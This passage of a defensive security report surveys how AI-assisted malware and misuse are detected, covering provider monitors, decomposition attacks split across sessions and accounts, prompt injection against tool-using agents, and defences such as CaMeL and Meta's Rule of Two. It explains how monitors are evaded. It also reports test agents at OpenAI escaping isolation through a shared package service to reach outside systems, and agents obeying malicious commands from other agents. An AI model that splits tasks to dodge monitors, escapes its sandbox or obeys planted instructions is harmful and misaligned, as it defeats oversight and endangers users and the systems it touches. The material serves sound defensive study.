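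An allowlist blocks connections to unapproved servers even when nobody knows that they run a model, whereas a list of known AI providers, such as the one in Elastic's rule, covers only the providers on it. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looks for exposed model servers to hijack for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. Such servers could belong to anybody, so no list of providers would include them.

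Inspection means examining the contents of permitted traffic. A firewall can normally read an encrypted request's destination but not its contents, so the organisation has to decrypt the request at a proxy to inspect it. Akamai recommends flagging requests to unusual domains and checking whether a supposed model request has the format of a real one. It also suggests watching for new files in folders that attackers often use.

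The format check would catch the trojan that Akamai found but not LAMEHUG, which sent correctly formed requests to a real model. Reading those requests might not help much either, because an administrator could have written them.

A proxy that decrypts requests could also check the API key in each one and allow only keys that belong to the organisation. This would have exposed SesameOp even at a company that used OpenAI constantly. It wouldn't stop NIK C2 from using a victim's own key, and in the Nx attack the computer, assistant and account all belonged to the employee. The proxy would also handle staff's confidential prompts in readable form, so the organisation would have one more system to protect.

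More broadly, Akamai advises organizations to know which AI services should be in use and to have a plan for "shadow AI", the tools that staff adopt without approval. The other detection methods depend on this knowledge. An analyst who doesn't know that the marketing department uses an AI translation tool can't distinguish the tool's traffic from malware's by destination alone.

### False alarms and missed attacks

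Defenders have very few figures to help them choose between these methods. SentinelLABS, Talos, Microsoft and Akamai don't seem to have published false alarm or missed attack rates for the searches and checks described here. Palo Alto Networks gives no such rates for its alert on model services, and the measures proposed in *Living Off the LLM* are untested.

Elastic (2026) comes closest to giving a false-alarm figure, reporting in a change note how much noise it removed by adjusting four rules.

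| What the rule covers | Noise removed | Left of every 100 unwanted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to an assistant's settings | 19% | 81 |
| An assistant contacting an unusual domain | 34% | 66 |
| An assistant opening sensitive files | 74% | 26 |
| Suspicious programs started by OpenClaw and related agents | 99% | 1 |

The last figure is so high because nearly all the noise came from two routine commands that display network information. None of the percentages is an error rate, because Elastic doesn't say how many alerts there were originally, how many were correct, or whether the adjusted rules miss more attacks.

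The only figure on missed attacks is Unit 42's 12 detections out of 12. Unit 42 started from a list of known files and checked separately whether each had appeared and whether it had caused an alert, so this method could have revealed a missed sample. But with only 12 samples, products that miss one in five would still catch them all about 7% of the time. The result also doesn't measure detection of runtime model calls.

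Even a low rate of false alarms can be too high when ordinary use is common. Suppose programs on 600 of a company's computers legitimately contact a model service every day, and a rule wrongly flags 1% of those computers daily. Analysts would have to check six false alarms a day, or about 2,200 a year, to find what might be a single real intrusion. If the company moved this work to 50 designated machines and blocked the other 550 from reaching models, the same rule would produce a false alarm about every two days, and any attempt to reach a model from a blocked machine would be worth investigating.

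## Detection by the model provider

A company's security tools can often detect only that one of its programs has contacted a model service. The model provider can also read each prompt and output, because it needs the prompt to produce the output. If the model uses tools, the provider can read the tool requests and the results that the customer's program sends back. It also knows which account sent each request, when, and from which IP address.

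The provider still doesn't see what happens to an answer afterwards, and attackers can combine several answers on their own computers.

A provider can search this traffic for misuse with monitors, which are separate programs (often language models themselves) that score text for signs of harm. A monitor can assess one message, one conversation, one account's history or a group of linked accounts.

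| What the monitor judges | An attack it might catch | An attack it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| One message | CLOSEDQUORUM's plainly malicious prompt | LAMEHUG's request for an inventory of a computer |
| One conversation | An agent that sends a phishing email and then collects the passwords | Hephaestus, which gave each agent only part of the job |
| One account over time | GTG-1002's long campaign against many organisations | The Nx malware, which used each victim's own account |
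| Linked accounts | The Nx malware's similar requests from many accounts | The part of exploit_agent's work that ran on the attackers' own hardware |

### One message

An attacker can get useful help from a model without sending it a suspicious message. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model wrote an ordinary program, and a weaker model that was less likely to refuse added the flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. Claude received only harmless programming questions, so even perfect monitoring of its messages would not have revealed the misuse.

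This pair showed the largest gain. Another weak model, Mistral 7B, already succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged the programs because security experts would have cost too much.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how well a monitor can recognise the pieces of a split task. They collected questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models can't answer, then had a weak model break each question into harmless-looking ones. The monitor had to distinguish these from pieces of similar questions that models answer freely.

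Researchers often measure a monitor by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety filter, reached 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split tasks. Training it on a fifth of the test's own prompts raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76, but a provider will rarely have examples that match the next attack so closely.

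The main results concern biology. On cybersecurity questions, attackers gained less from splitting the task, partly because the models refused fewer of the direct questions.

### One conversation

A monitor that reads the whole conversation can identify how the requests fit together, which the models themselves often fail to do. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that agents refused harmful tasks less often, and attacks succeeded more often, when the same tasks arrived in parts.

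Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built on the data from *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks* (2025). In that earlier paper, Chen and colleagues split harmful agent tasks into series of requests and credited a monitor if it raised an alarm no later than the request that made the goal achievable. They also found that mixing unrelated harmless requests into the series made the harm harder to recognise. Pramod and colleagues turned 582 harmful and 583 harmless series into full conversations, with one model playing both the agent and its tools. They then added prompt injections and other variants, which brought the total to about 6,200 transcripts, and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them.

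Monitors that assessed the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on prompt injections. Monitors that assessed the content of the conversation reached only 0.52 on injections, little better than chance.

But the monitors often raised alarms at the wrong time on split tasks. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would have interrupted a customer who had done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 would have come after the attacker had the passwords. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely only if it came after the agent first committed to a harmful action and before it completed the goal. All the monitors did poorly by this measure on split tasks, even though this window was typically ten messages long, compared with two for injections.

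A monitor can have a high AUC even if it mostly detects attacks after they have succeeded. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, recommends that researchers report how much information a monitor had access to and the earliest point at which the harmful aim could be identified.

### One account over time

A monitor that judges each conversation separately doesn't take earlier ones into account, and a customer can start a new one at any time. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested how much this helps attackers. It split two harmful projects, one of them a phishing kit, into steps and gave the steps to nine models. An attack counted as successful if it achieved at least half the items on a checklist. Attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when all the steps came in one prompt, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each came in a new conversation. Gemini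 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful rise.

Their monitor, also called Magnet, records which attack components each account has obtained. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and ticks off any components they contain. Ticks are permanent, so unrelated sessions don't dilute the record. For example, an attack might need a copied login page, a deceptive email and a place to host the page. If a customer gets the page on Monday, chats about football on Tuesday and gets the email on Friday, the account has two of the three components, even though Friday's session alone may look like help with a letter.

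On 336 test histories, a monitor that judged each session separately found 44.6% of the attacks, while Magnet found 75.0%. A third monitor, which picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history, found 72.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from looking across sessions rather than from Magnet's checklist. But the checklist was more robust when a history was flooded with 25 copies of one session, finding 66% of the attacks compared with 43% for the third monitor.

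Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has listed in advance, and it is no better than the models themselves at distinguishing a hired tester from a criminal.

In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues tested a monitor that kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, keeping these prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86, but attackers could still make the monitor less effective by sending large numbers of harmless queries.

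A provider can also search past queries for ones that seem to serve the same purpose as a new query. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, trained a small model to do this and passed the queries it found to a judge model. Judges with about 8 billion parameters recognised roughly half of the harmful tasks when given one related query and about three quarters when given five. Their alerts were almost as accurate with five queries as with one.

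The search for related queries is the weak point. The researchers hid the test queries among 50,000 real ones and added others that looked similar but had different aims. The best search model still ranked a related query first 77% of the time, but for harmful tasks alone, the models they compared did so only 51% to 62% of the time.

### Linked accounts

An attacker who opens a new account for each task leaves little history in any one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack of this kind to test defences. A weaker model kept the overall plan and gave each GPT-5.2 agent only one piece of a difficult security exercise. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds.

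Their own monitor scores each request separately, then groups it with similar requests from any account. One doubtful request may mean little, but once enough suspicion has built up in a group, a second model reads its most suspicious requests together. About 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

When harmless conversations outnumbered attack conversations 100 to 1, the monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns, while a standard monitor caught 55%. Both refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At 10 to 1, the monitor caught over 80%, with a somewhat higher rate of false alarms. The monitor helps, but it becomes less effective as the attack gets rarer, and real attacks are much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

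Six people with full knowledge of how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. They found that superficial changes could scatter an attack over several groups, so the researchers adjusted the grouping. Some testers tried prompt injection against the monitor itself, and it caught these attempts in 82% of sessions. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse them across accounts.

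Providers should find it even easier to recognise embedded prompts across accounts. Every copy of LAMEHUG sent the same two prompts, and the Nx malware sent a few versions of one request from many victims' accounts. No provider seems to have reported catching either this way, but grouping similar requests looks more promising for this kind of malware than studying any single customer.

Detection is harder when nothing links the accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten policies on 91 split tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. They conclude that defenders need additional measures, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how customers use the answers.

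An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' models creates the same difficulty, because each company sees only its own share. Isak and Dressman didn't test this, but they expect it to make attacks more successful, since the attacker could send each step to whichever model is worst at detecting the harm in it.

### A hundred attacks in ten million sessions

Researchers usually test monitors on data in which attacks are common. Attacks are rare in a provider's real traffic, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms.

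Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 malicious sessions and 99,999 harmless ones, so about one alert in 1,050 is real.

If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, reviewing these alerts would take over 8,300 hours. If the 10 million sessions are one day's traffic, the provider would need more than a thousand reviewers, most of whom would see no attack that day. Blocking every flagged session automatically would save their wages but interrupt about 100,000 innocent sessions a day. For half the alerts to be real without a further check, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 105,000.

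A second check is more practical. Suppose a slower, more careful model reads only the flagged sessions, and it also catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. About 90 attacks and 1,000 false alarms remain flagged. One alert in twelve is now real, and eleven or twelve people can review them all in a day. But the provider now misses ten attacks instead of five.

This calculation assumes that the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If the first flagged a security tester because the work looked like an attack, the second may well flag them too. If the second model clears only 90% of the false alarms, 10,000 remain, and reviewing them takes more than a hundred people. The second check is therefore more useful if it has new evidence, such as the account's history or similar requests from other accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in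 2026 provides such evidence by showing the second model a whole group of requests.

The example's 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic compared with published tests. That monitor's rate of 1.47% would mean 147,000 false alarms in 10 million harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors a rate of up to 10%, which would mean up to a million.

About 95% of Magnet's alerts were correct in a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless histories, 168 of each. It wrongly flagged six of the harmless histories, a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. At that rate, 10 million harmless histories would produce about 360,000 false alarms. Ordinary customers would probably set off fewer, because some of the test's harmless histories came from failed attacks.

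### Hidden marks in stolen documents

A provider could avoid some of this guesswork if stolen files contained identifiers it could detect. In March 2026, a New York University team that included some of PromptLock's creators proposed a way to do this in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026). An organisation hides identifiers in the text of its real files or of decoys with tempting names, where a reader won't notice them. When someone submits text to a model, a filter checks it for identifiers before it reaches the model and blocks the text if it finds one.

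The team tested each of its two recommended combinations of marks on 100 documents. The table gives the share of documents in which the filter could still find the identifier.

| What happens to the text on the way | Marked real files | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up by a website or service | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden marks | 0% | 97% |
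| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports 100% for all methods in the first two situations. That figure is too high, because two of the four individual methods dropped to zero after routine clean-up. None of the 800 checks on unmarked documents produced a false match.

The team then ran ransomware modelled on PromptLock against 288 files, two of which could carry marks. Without the filter, the ransomware encrypted its targets and wrote a ransom note within three minutes. With the filter, it sent the model a marked file after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in another, and the filter then cut it off from the model before it had encrypted anything.

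In this test, the researchers ran the filter themselves, in front of a model on their own network. In practice, providers would have to check incoming text and be able to verify each organisation's identifiers. Raz and colleagues leave open how to distribute keys, whom to alert and what the law allows. A company can run the filter on its own AI traffic without a provider's help, but this won't catch an attacker who submits the files from somewhere else.

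An attacker could also choose a provider that doesn't take part, or run a model privately. The researchers accept the gap left by private models because most attackers use hosted ones, and they cite PromptLock as malware that deliberately relies on outside services. But the original PromptLock experiments used models on the experimenters' own hardware.

Even without false matches, the filter can raise false alarms. An employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a marked contract would set it off, and the alert is useful only if the company forbids this. When a coding assistant reads a marked file, the provider can't tell whether the programmer or malware started the assistant. The marks would not have helped detect LAMEHUG, because it uploaded stolen documents to the attackers and sent none to the model.

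### Bans, revoked keys and warnings

Once a provider is confident it has found an attacker, it can close the account or revoke the API key. This stops malware that has no other way to reach a model, but a person running an attack by hand can open another account. Brown and colleagues argue in their 2025 benchmark that switching accounts is difficult and risky for the attacker, because each new account may need its own means of payment or proof of identity, and frequent switching can look suspicious. They suggest that providers could make switching harder by checking customers' identities more strictly, as banks have to.

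They also cite Anthropic's bans in the GTG-1002 case as evidence that action against accounts can work on a sophisticated group. This is rather weak support, because Anthropic didn't say how the group divided its work among accounts or whether it came back under other names.

Resold access makes an account's history less useful for detecting attacks. A reseller sends requests from many customers through its own account, so the provider may see one customer where there are hundreds. Harmless requests from different people can then together look like an attack. If the provider bans the account, it cuts off all the reseller's customers, and an attacker among them can go to another reseller.

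A stolen API key also mixes the attacker's requests with the owner's normal work. Revoking the key stops the owner from paying for the attacker's requests, but the attacker may soon buy another.

Companies can also warn each other. After Microsoft reported SesameOp to OpenAI, OpenAI closed an account it might not have found alone, since the attackers had hardly used its models. Warnings between providers would be most useful against malware such as CLOSEDQUORUM, which fills in the same prompt template each time, because each provider could search its traffic for the template's fixed wording.

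A warning about a campaign like GTG-1002 would be harder to use, because the campaign's requests changed with every target and many resembled normal security work. The company receiving the warning would need details that stay the same across targets, such as a payment card or an internet address, and attackers can change those too. It must also be willing to act. None of these measures works against attackers who run the model themselves.

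Blocking a request can help an attacker learn what triggers the monitor. In tests by Sun and colleagues, a few policies did well against attackers who had only one attempt, but lost nearly all of that advantage when the attackers could try again.

### Keeping customers' prompts

A monitor that looks across sessions needs a record of what customers did in earlier ones, which can include conversations about illness, debt and divorce. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method would require storing and searching sensitive histories, which raises questions about consent, who may see the records, and how long to keep them. They also warn that a monitor could mistake unrelated queries for parts of a harmful plan and block an honest customer.

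Providers already store conversations so that their assistants can remember them, but a customer who wants this feature hasn't thereby agreed to a search for signs of crime. Liao and colleagues mention memory features only to show that searching across sessions is technically realistic, and they rightly treat privacy as a separate problem.

A monitor can work with less stored data. Magnet could keep a list of ticks for each account and delete the conversations, but a reviewer would then have nothing to check before banning a customer, and the customer would have nothing to dispute. The 2025 benchmark's memory holds at most 30 prompts per user. Brown and colleagues present this limit as a way to save money, but it would also reduce how much a provider keeps. However, the most suspicious-looking prompts may also be the most private, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses.

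Document marks protect privacy better. Raz and colleagues note that an identifier reveals nothing about the file's contents, and the filter doesn't need to keep the text of earlier conversations.

Stricter identity checks would let a provider link accounts without storing more prompts, but they would make it harder for anyone to use a model anonymously, including people with good reasons to do so. Short retention periods make slow attacks harder to detect. If a provider deletes its records after thirty days, it will never hold more than about a third of the records of an attack spread evenly over three months.

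## Securing deployed tool-using models

An owner who finds a planted memory can delete it, but the assistant may already have acted on it. Developers therefore need to limit what an assistant can do while it is following the wrong instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The model can request an action, but separate software checks the request against a fixed policy and decides whether to carry it out.

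When software checks each action a model requests against a policy, the reason for the request doesn't matter. If the software lets an assistant email only its owner's colleagues, neither a planted instruction nor a misunderstanding can make it email a stranger. This works only if the policy is right and every action passes through the check. The check also shouldn't depend on another language model, because an attacker may be able to mislead that one too.

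### What training and filters achieve

Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, and newer models do this much better than older ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 949 tasks each, with instructions planted in some of the content. With no other defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. The low rate for the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 2.1%, probably has a different explanation, since the model completed only 28% of harmless tasks and may have been too weak to carry out the attacks.

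These attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can try again with different wording. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general immunity, and cite a large public competition in which attacks worked on every leading model tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks that adapt to a defence succeed in cases where fixed attacks fail. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack in that study, but that result is weak evidence of how it would perform against a persistent attacker.

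Filters miss many attacks even when the attacks aren't adapted to evade them. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Llama Prompt Guard 2 recognised 326 of 935 planted instructions (34.9%) and none of 108 attacks that supplied false data instead of instructions. A forged invoice with the wrong account number, for example, contains no instruction to detect. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

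Training and filters are still worth having. They cause users little inconvenience, and an attacker who has to make more attempts is more likely to leave traces.

### Limits around the model

Least privilege means giving an assistant only the access that its task requires. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. If the agent had been unable to write to the logs, it could not have altered them, however the request was worded. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is finished. In the Nx attack, by contrast, most of the stolen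 GitHub tokens still worked days later.

Limiting an assistant to the permissions it needs is harder than doing so for a phone app. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list those permissions in advance, but an assistant may get a different job with every message. Christodorescu and colleagues regard translating ordinary requests into precise policies as an unsolved research problem.

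A simpler rule, which David C takes from an online discussion, is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant could then summarise a stranger's calendar invitation but couldn't open Zoom on the owner's phone. The restriction would have to last as long as the text stayed in the conversation, because the instructions in the Gemini attack took effect only when the owner sent another message.

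Developers can restrict outgoing connections to make it harder for attackers to send out stolen data. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown sites, but not before running a common network-testing command. Researchers found that instructions hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use this command to send out the programmer's API keys. A list of permitted websites can also fail if one of them lets anyone publish pages, as GitHub did when Rehberger used it to control ChatGPT. Limiting the type of connection isn't always enough either. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant with permission to send email can leak data in a plausible message, so limiting the recipients is more useful.

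The software can ask a person to approve actions that are high-impact or hard to undo. According to the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the Nx attack, the malware could switch off approval requests when it started an assistant, so a company would need to prevent other programs from changing that setting. The request should also show the actual recipient and data, because a misled model may describe them wrongly. *AGATE* (2026), a proposed defence that checks agents' tool calls, doesn't allow an action just because a model states that it is safe or approved.

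Writes to memory need a separate check, because the assistant will treat what it has stored as reliable in later conversations. The application can ask the user before saving anything. It can also record where each memory came from, so that the assistant doesn't later treat a sentence from a web page as the user's own preference.

Isolation limits the damage if these checks fail. An agent can run its commands in a sandbox, cut off from other systems and the internet. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a failure of isolation that involved no outside attacker. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards off, agents that were supposed to be separate had access to the same service for downloading software packages, and used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an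 OpenAI research cluster. The paper concludes that the isolation was incomplete, not that isolation is useless. This is fair, but most organisations share services of this kind, and they can easily forget that such a service can make connections on an agent's behalf.

Finally, logs should record who requested each action and what the agent had read before it acted. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's wide access to approve payments. The logs look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job, so an investigator would need those details to reconstruct the attack. David C suggests also recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to their logs, but admit that the logs can be so long and repetitive that useful signals are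 hard to find.

### Countermeasures by stage

Brodt and colleagues match countermeasures to the stages of promptware and rate how much each one restricts or interrupts the user. The table gives a selection.

| Stage | Countermeasure | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Filter incoming text | Low |
| | Fix the plan before reading outside text | Medium |
| | Give outside text to a separate model | High |
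| Privilege escalation | Train the model to resist | Low |
| | Require several agents to agree | Medium |
| Reconnaissance | None | |
| Persistence | Clean stored documents | Low |
| | Ask before writing to memory | Medium |
| | Reset the system regularly | High |
| Command and control | Filter fetched text | Low |
| Lateral movement | Isolate sensitive data from the model | Low |
| | Limit the tools available at each step | Medium |
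| Action on the objective | Compare each action with the user's aims | Low |
| | Ask before important actions | Medium |
| | Run actions in a sandbox | High |

Measures that have little effect on usability mostly make an attack less likely to succeed, while those that rule out some attacks tend to restrict the user as well. Brodt and colleagues conclude that all preventive measures significantly affect usability. This is slightly too strong, because they rate the effect of one measure, a set of programmed rules for what the assistant may do, as anywhere from low to high depending on how strict the rules are.

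The paper lists no defenses against reconnaissance, although Brodt and colleagues recommend constraining it in their Lawfare essay. Least privilege helps indirectly, since an assistant with access to less information has less to reveal. The paper also has no separate section on command and control. Restricting outgoing connections would be an obvious measure, because an assistant that can't reach the attacker's page can't fetch new instructions from it.

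### How CaMeL works

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is a design that combines several of these limits. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025, building on the software developer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an assistant between two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design clearly.

The first model, called the privileged model, receives the user's request but no outside content. It writes a plan for the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then runs the program and calls the tools. When the task requires reading an email or a web page, the software gives the text to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. This model extracts the information the program needs, and the software stores it without passing it to the first model.

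A school secretary might ask such an assistant to find a teacher's email about a trip and send the caterer the number of pupils. The first model writes a program that finds the email, has the second model extract the number, and sends it to the caterer. If someone has planted a line in the email asking for the parents' phone numbers, the second model may well be fooled, but it can't look up or send anything, and the email can't add a step to the program that would.

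The email could still supply false data. If the secretary had also asked the assistant to take the caterer's address from the email, an attacker could have put in their own. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a policy, which might forbid sending pupils' details to an address that came from an email.

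### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues reran their 949 tasks with CaMeL. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They had set no policies, so the drop came from separating the plan from outside content.

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss is therefore shrinking as models improve, but so is the measured benefit, because attacks on these two models rarely or never worked without CaMeL. For such models, the case for using CaMeL depends on whether it stops attacks that the test didn't include.

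Most of the failures happened because CaMeL has to plan before it reads any data. If the teacher's email says that the trip has moved to another day and the caterer needs to confirm first, an ordinary assistant can add a step, while CaMeL can only follow branches already in its program. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the program continued anyway.

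CaMeL's results also depend on its policies. In the study of false data, it let through 23.1% of attacks with normal policies and none with strict ones, but the researchers note that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus* and found a harsher trade-off between security and usefulness. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With policies, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. The contrast with the 0.2% that Peters-Gill and colleagues measured without policies suggests that the choice of attacks and models matters a great deal.

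*AutoDojo* similarly found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but that it reduced usefulness more than any other on four of five models. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, partly because the model has to write a program.

Some tasks defeat the separation itself. Garby and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. Without policies, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever tool request the file contained. This is hardly a design fault, since the user had asked the assistant to follow the file's instructions.

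### Several agents at once

CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent gave orders to a database agent and a notification agent, all three using CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the database contained a planted request to email the details to someone else. The main and database agents followed their plans. However, the main agent included the summary in its order to the notification agent, which treated the entire order as coming from its user and sent the email.

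The isolated parts of Gemini and ChatGPT failed in much the same way, by passing an attacker's text to a part with more access. Models may be particularly unguarded when a request comes from another agent. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models as agents and found that every one ran malicious commands when another agent asked, including models that had refused the same commands from other sources.

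Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. No attack succeeded in their tests of this version, and the share of completed maintenance tasks fell by only another 3.2 percentage points on average. The method works for systems in which each agent receives instructions from one other agent, but they haven't extended it to agents that exchange messages with each other. It inherits a flaw from CaMeL's software, which can lose track of a label when outside data influences a value only indirectly.

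CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time while the program is running, so it can complete most of a long job before blocking a later step. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before it runs. If a company required approval before an agent disconnects any computer from the network, CaMeLoT would reject a plan without that step, return an explanation to the model and prompt it for a new plan. It can also reject safe plans, because its simplified version of a loop can include runs that would never happen.

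### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies will rebuild their assistants around CaMeL, but they can use a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that make prompt injection dangerous in combination:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy content.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of the three within one session. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or something equally reliable should check them.

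Meta gives an example for each pair. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the customer's private details (A and B), so it must ask before booking anything and may not visit web addresses it has constructed itself. A research assistant reads the web and fills in forms (A and C), so it runs in a browser without the user's logins. A programming agent can change a company's internal systems (B and C), so it reads only material from approved authors. An agent may also switch between pairs during a session, as long as an attacker can't use planted text to reach private data and send it out.

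The attack on ChatGPT's memory needed all three properties. ChatGPT read a web page that planted the instructions, had access to the user's private conversations and could send them out. Many coding assistants also have all three by default, because they read other people's code, have access to keys and run commands, so under Meta's rule a person should supervise them.

Meta's rule is meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection. Meta doesn't claim that an agent with only two of the three properties is safe, and it lists several things the rule doesn't cover, including spam, agents' own mistakes and help for attackers. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every pair of properties "Safe". This label is misleading, because an agent that processes untrusted input and can make changes or communicate externally can still post abuse or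 delete a public page, even without access to private data.

The rule is also weak because it covers only one session. An assistant with a memory could read a malicious page on Monday, when it has no access to private data, and store the planted instructions. On Tuesday it might open the owner's email and send messages, apparently without reading anything untrustworthy. The rule works here only if the developer also treats the memory as untrustworthy.

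Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval shifts the burden to users, who often fail at it. The company sells security services, but Meta also admits that users may confirm a warning blindly. Meta is looking into agents that could supervise instead, which would bring back the problem of one model judging another. It also recommends using its Prompt Guard filters in addition to the rule, but they should not replace it, because one of them missed about two thirds of planted instructions when tested.

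### Official guidance

The agencies' joint guidance of May 2026 recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. It also advises them to give agents little access at first, extend it gradually, and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. Many organisations have already gone beyond this cautious advice. The guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

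The UK's National Cyber Security Centre contributed to that guidance and has published its own. In a December 2025 post, David C warns that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises later advice from the centre, which includes using safe default settings, checking third-party components, and covering loss of control over an agent in incident plans.

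In the United States, NIST asked companies and researchers whether its existing security frameworks need additions for agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that the most common answer, given by Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to extend those frameworks instead of creating new ones. Large companies that already follow the frameworks would naturally prefer this, but the joint guidance also recommends treating agent security as part of ordinary cyber security. A practical advantage of this approach is that security teams already know how to restrict an account or review a log.

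### When the attacker is the user

All these measures protect an assistant's owner from text written by others, but they do little when the attacker is the user. CaMeL is designed to treat the user's request as trusted, and requiring the user to approve an action doesn't stop an attacker who can give that approval.

In Check Point's demonstration with Grok and Copilot, each assistant read an untrustworthy page and contacted the outside world but needed no private data, so it complied with the Rule of Two and was still useful as a relay. Neither the relay nor LAMEHUG had to take over a model.

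A public service has to rely on other controls, such as requiring a login, limiting which web pages it will fetch for a visitor, refusing harmful requests and watching accounts for misuse. Microsoft's change to how Copilot fetches pages is one such control. These controls also affect honest users. A service that fetched only pages already listed by a search engine would be harder to use as a relay, but it couldn't summarise a page published that morning.

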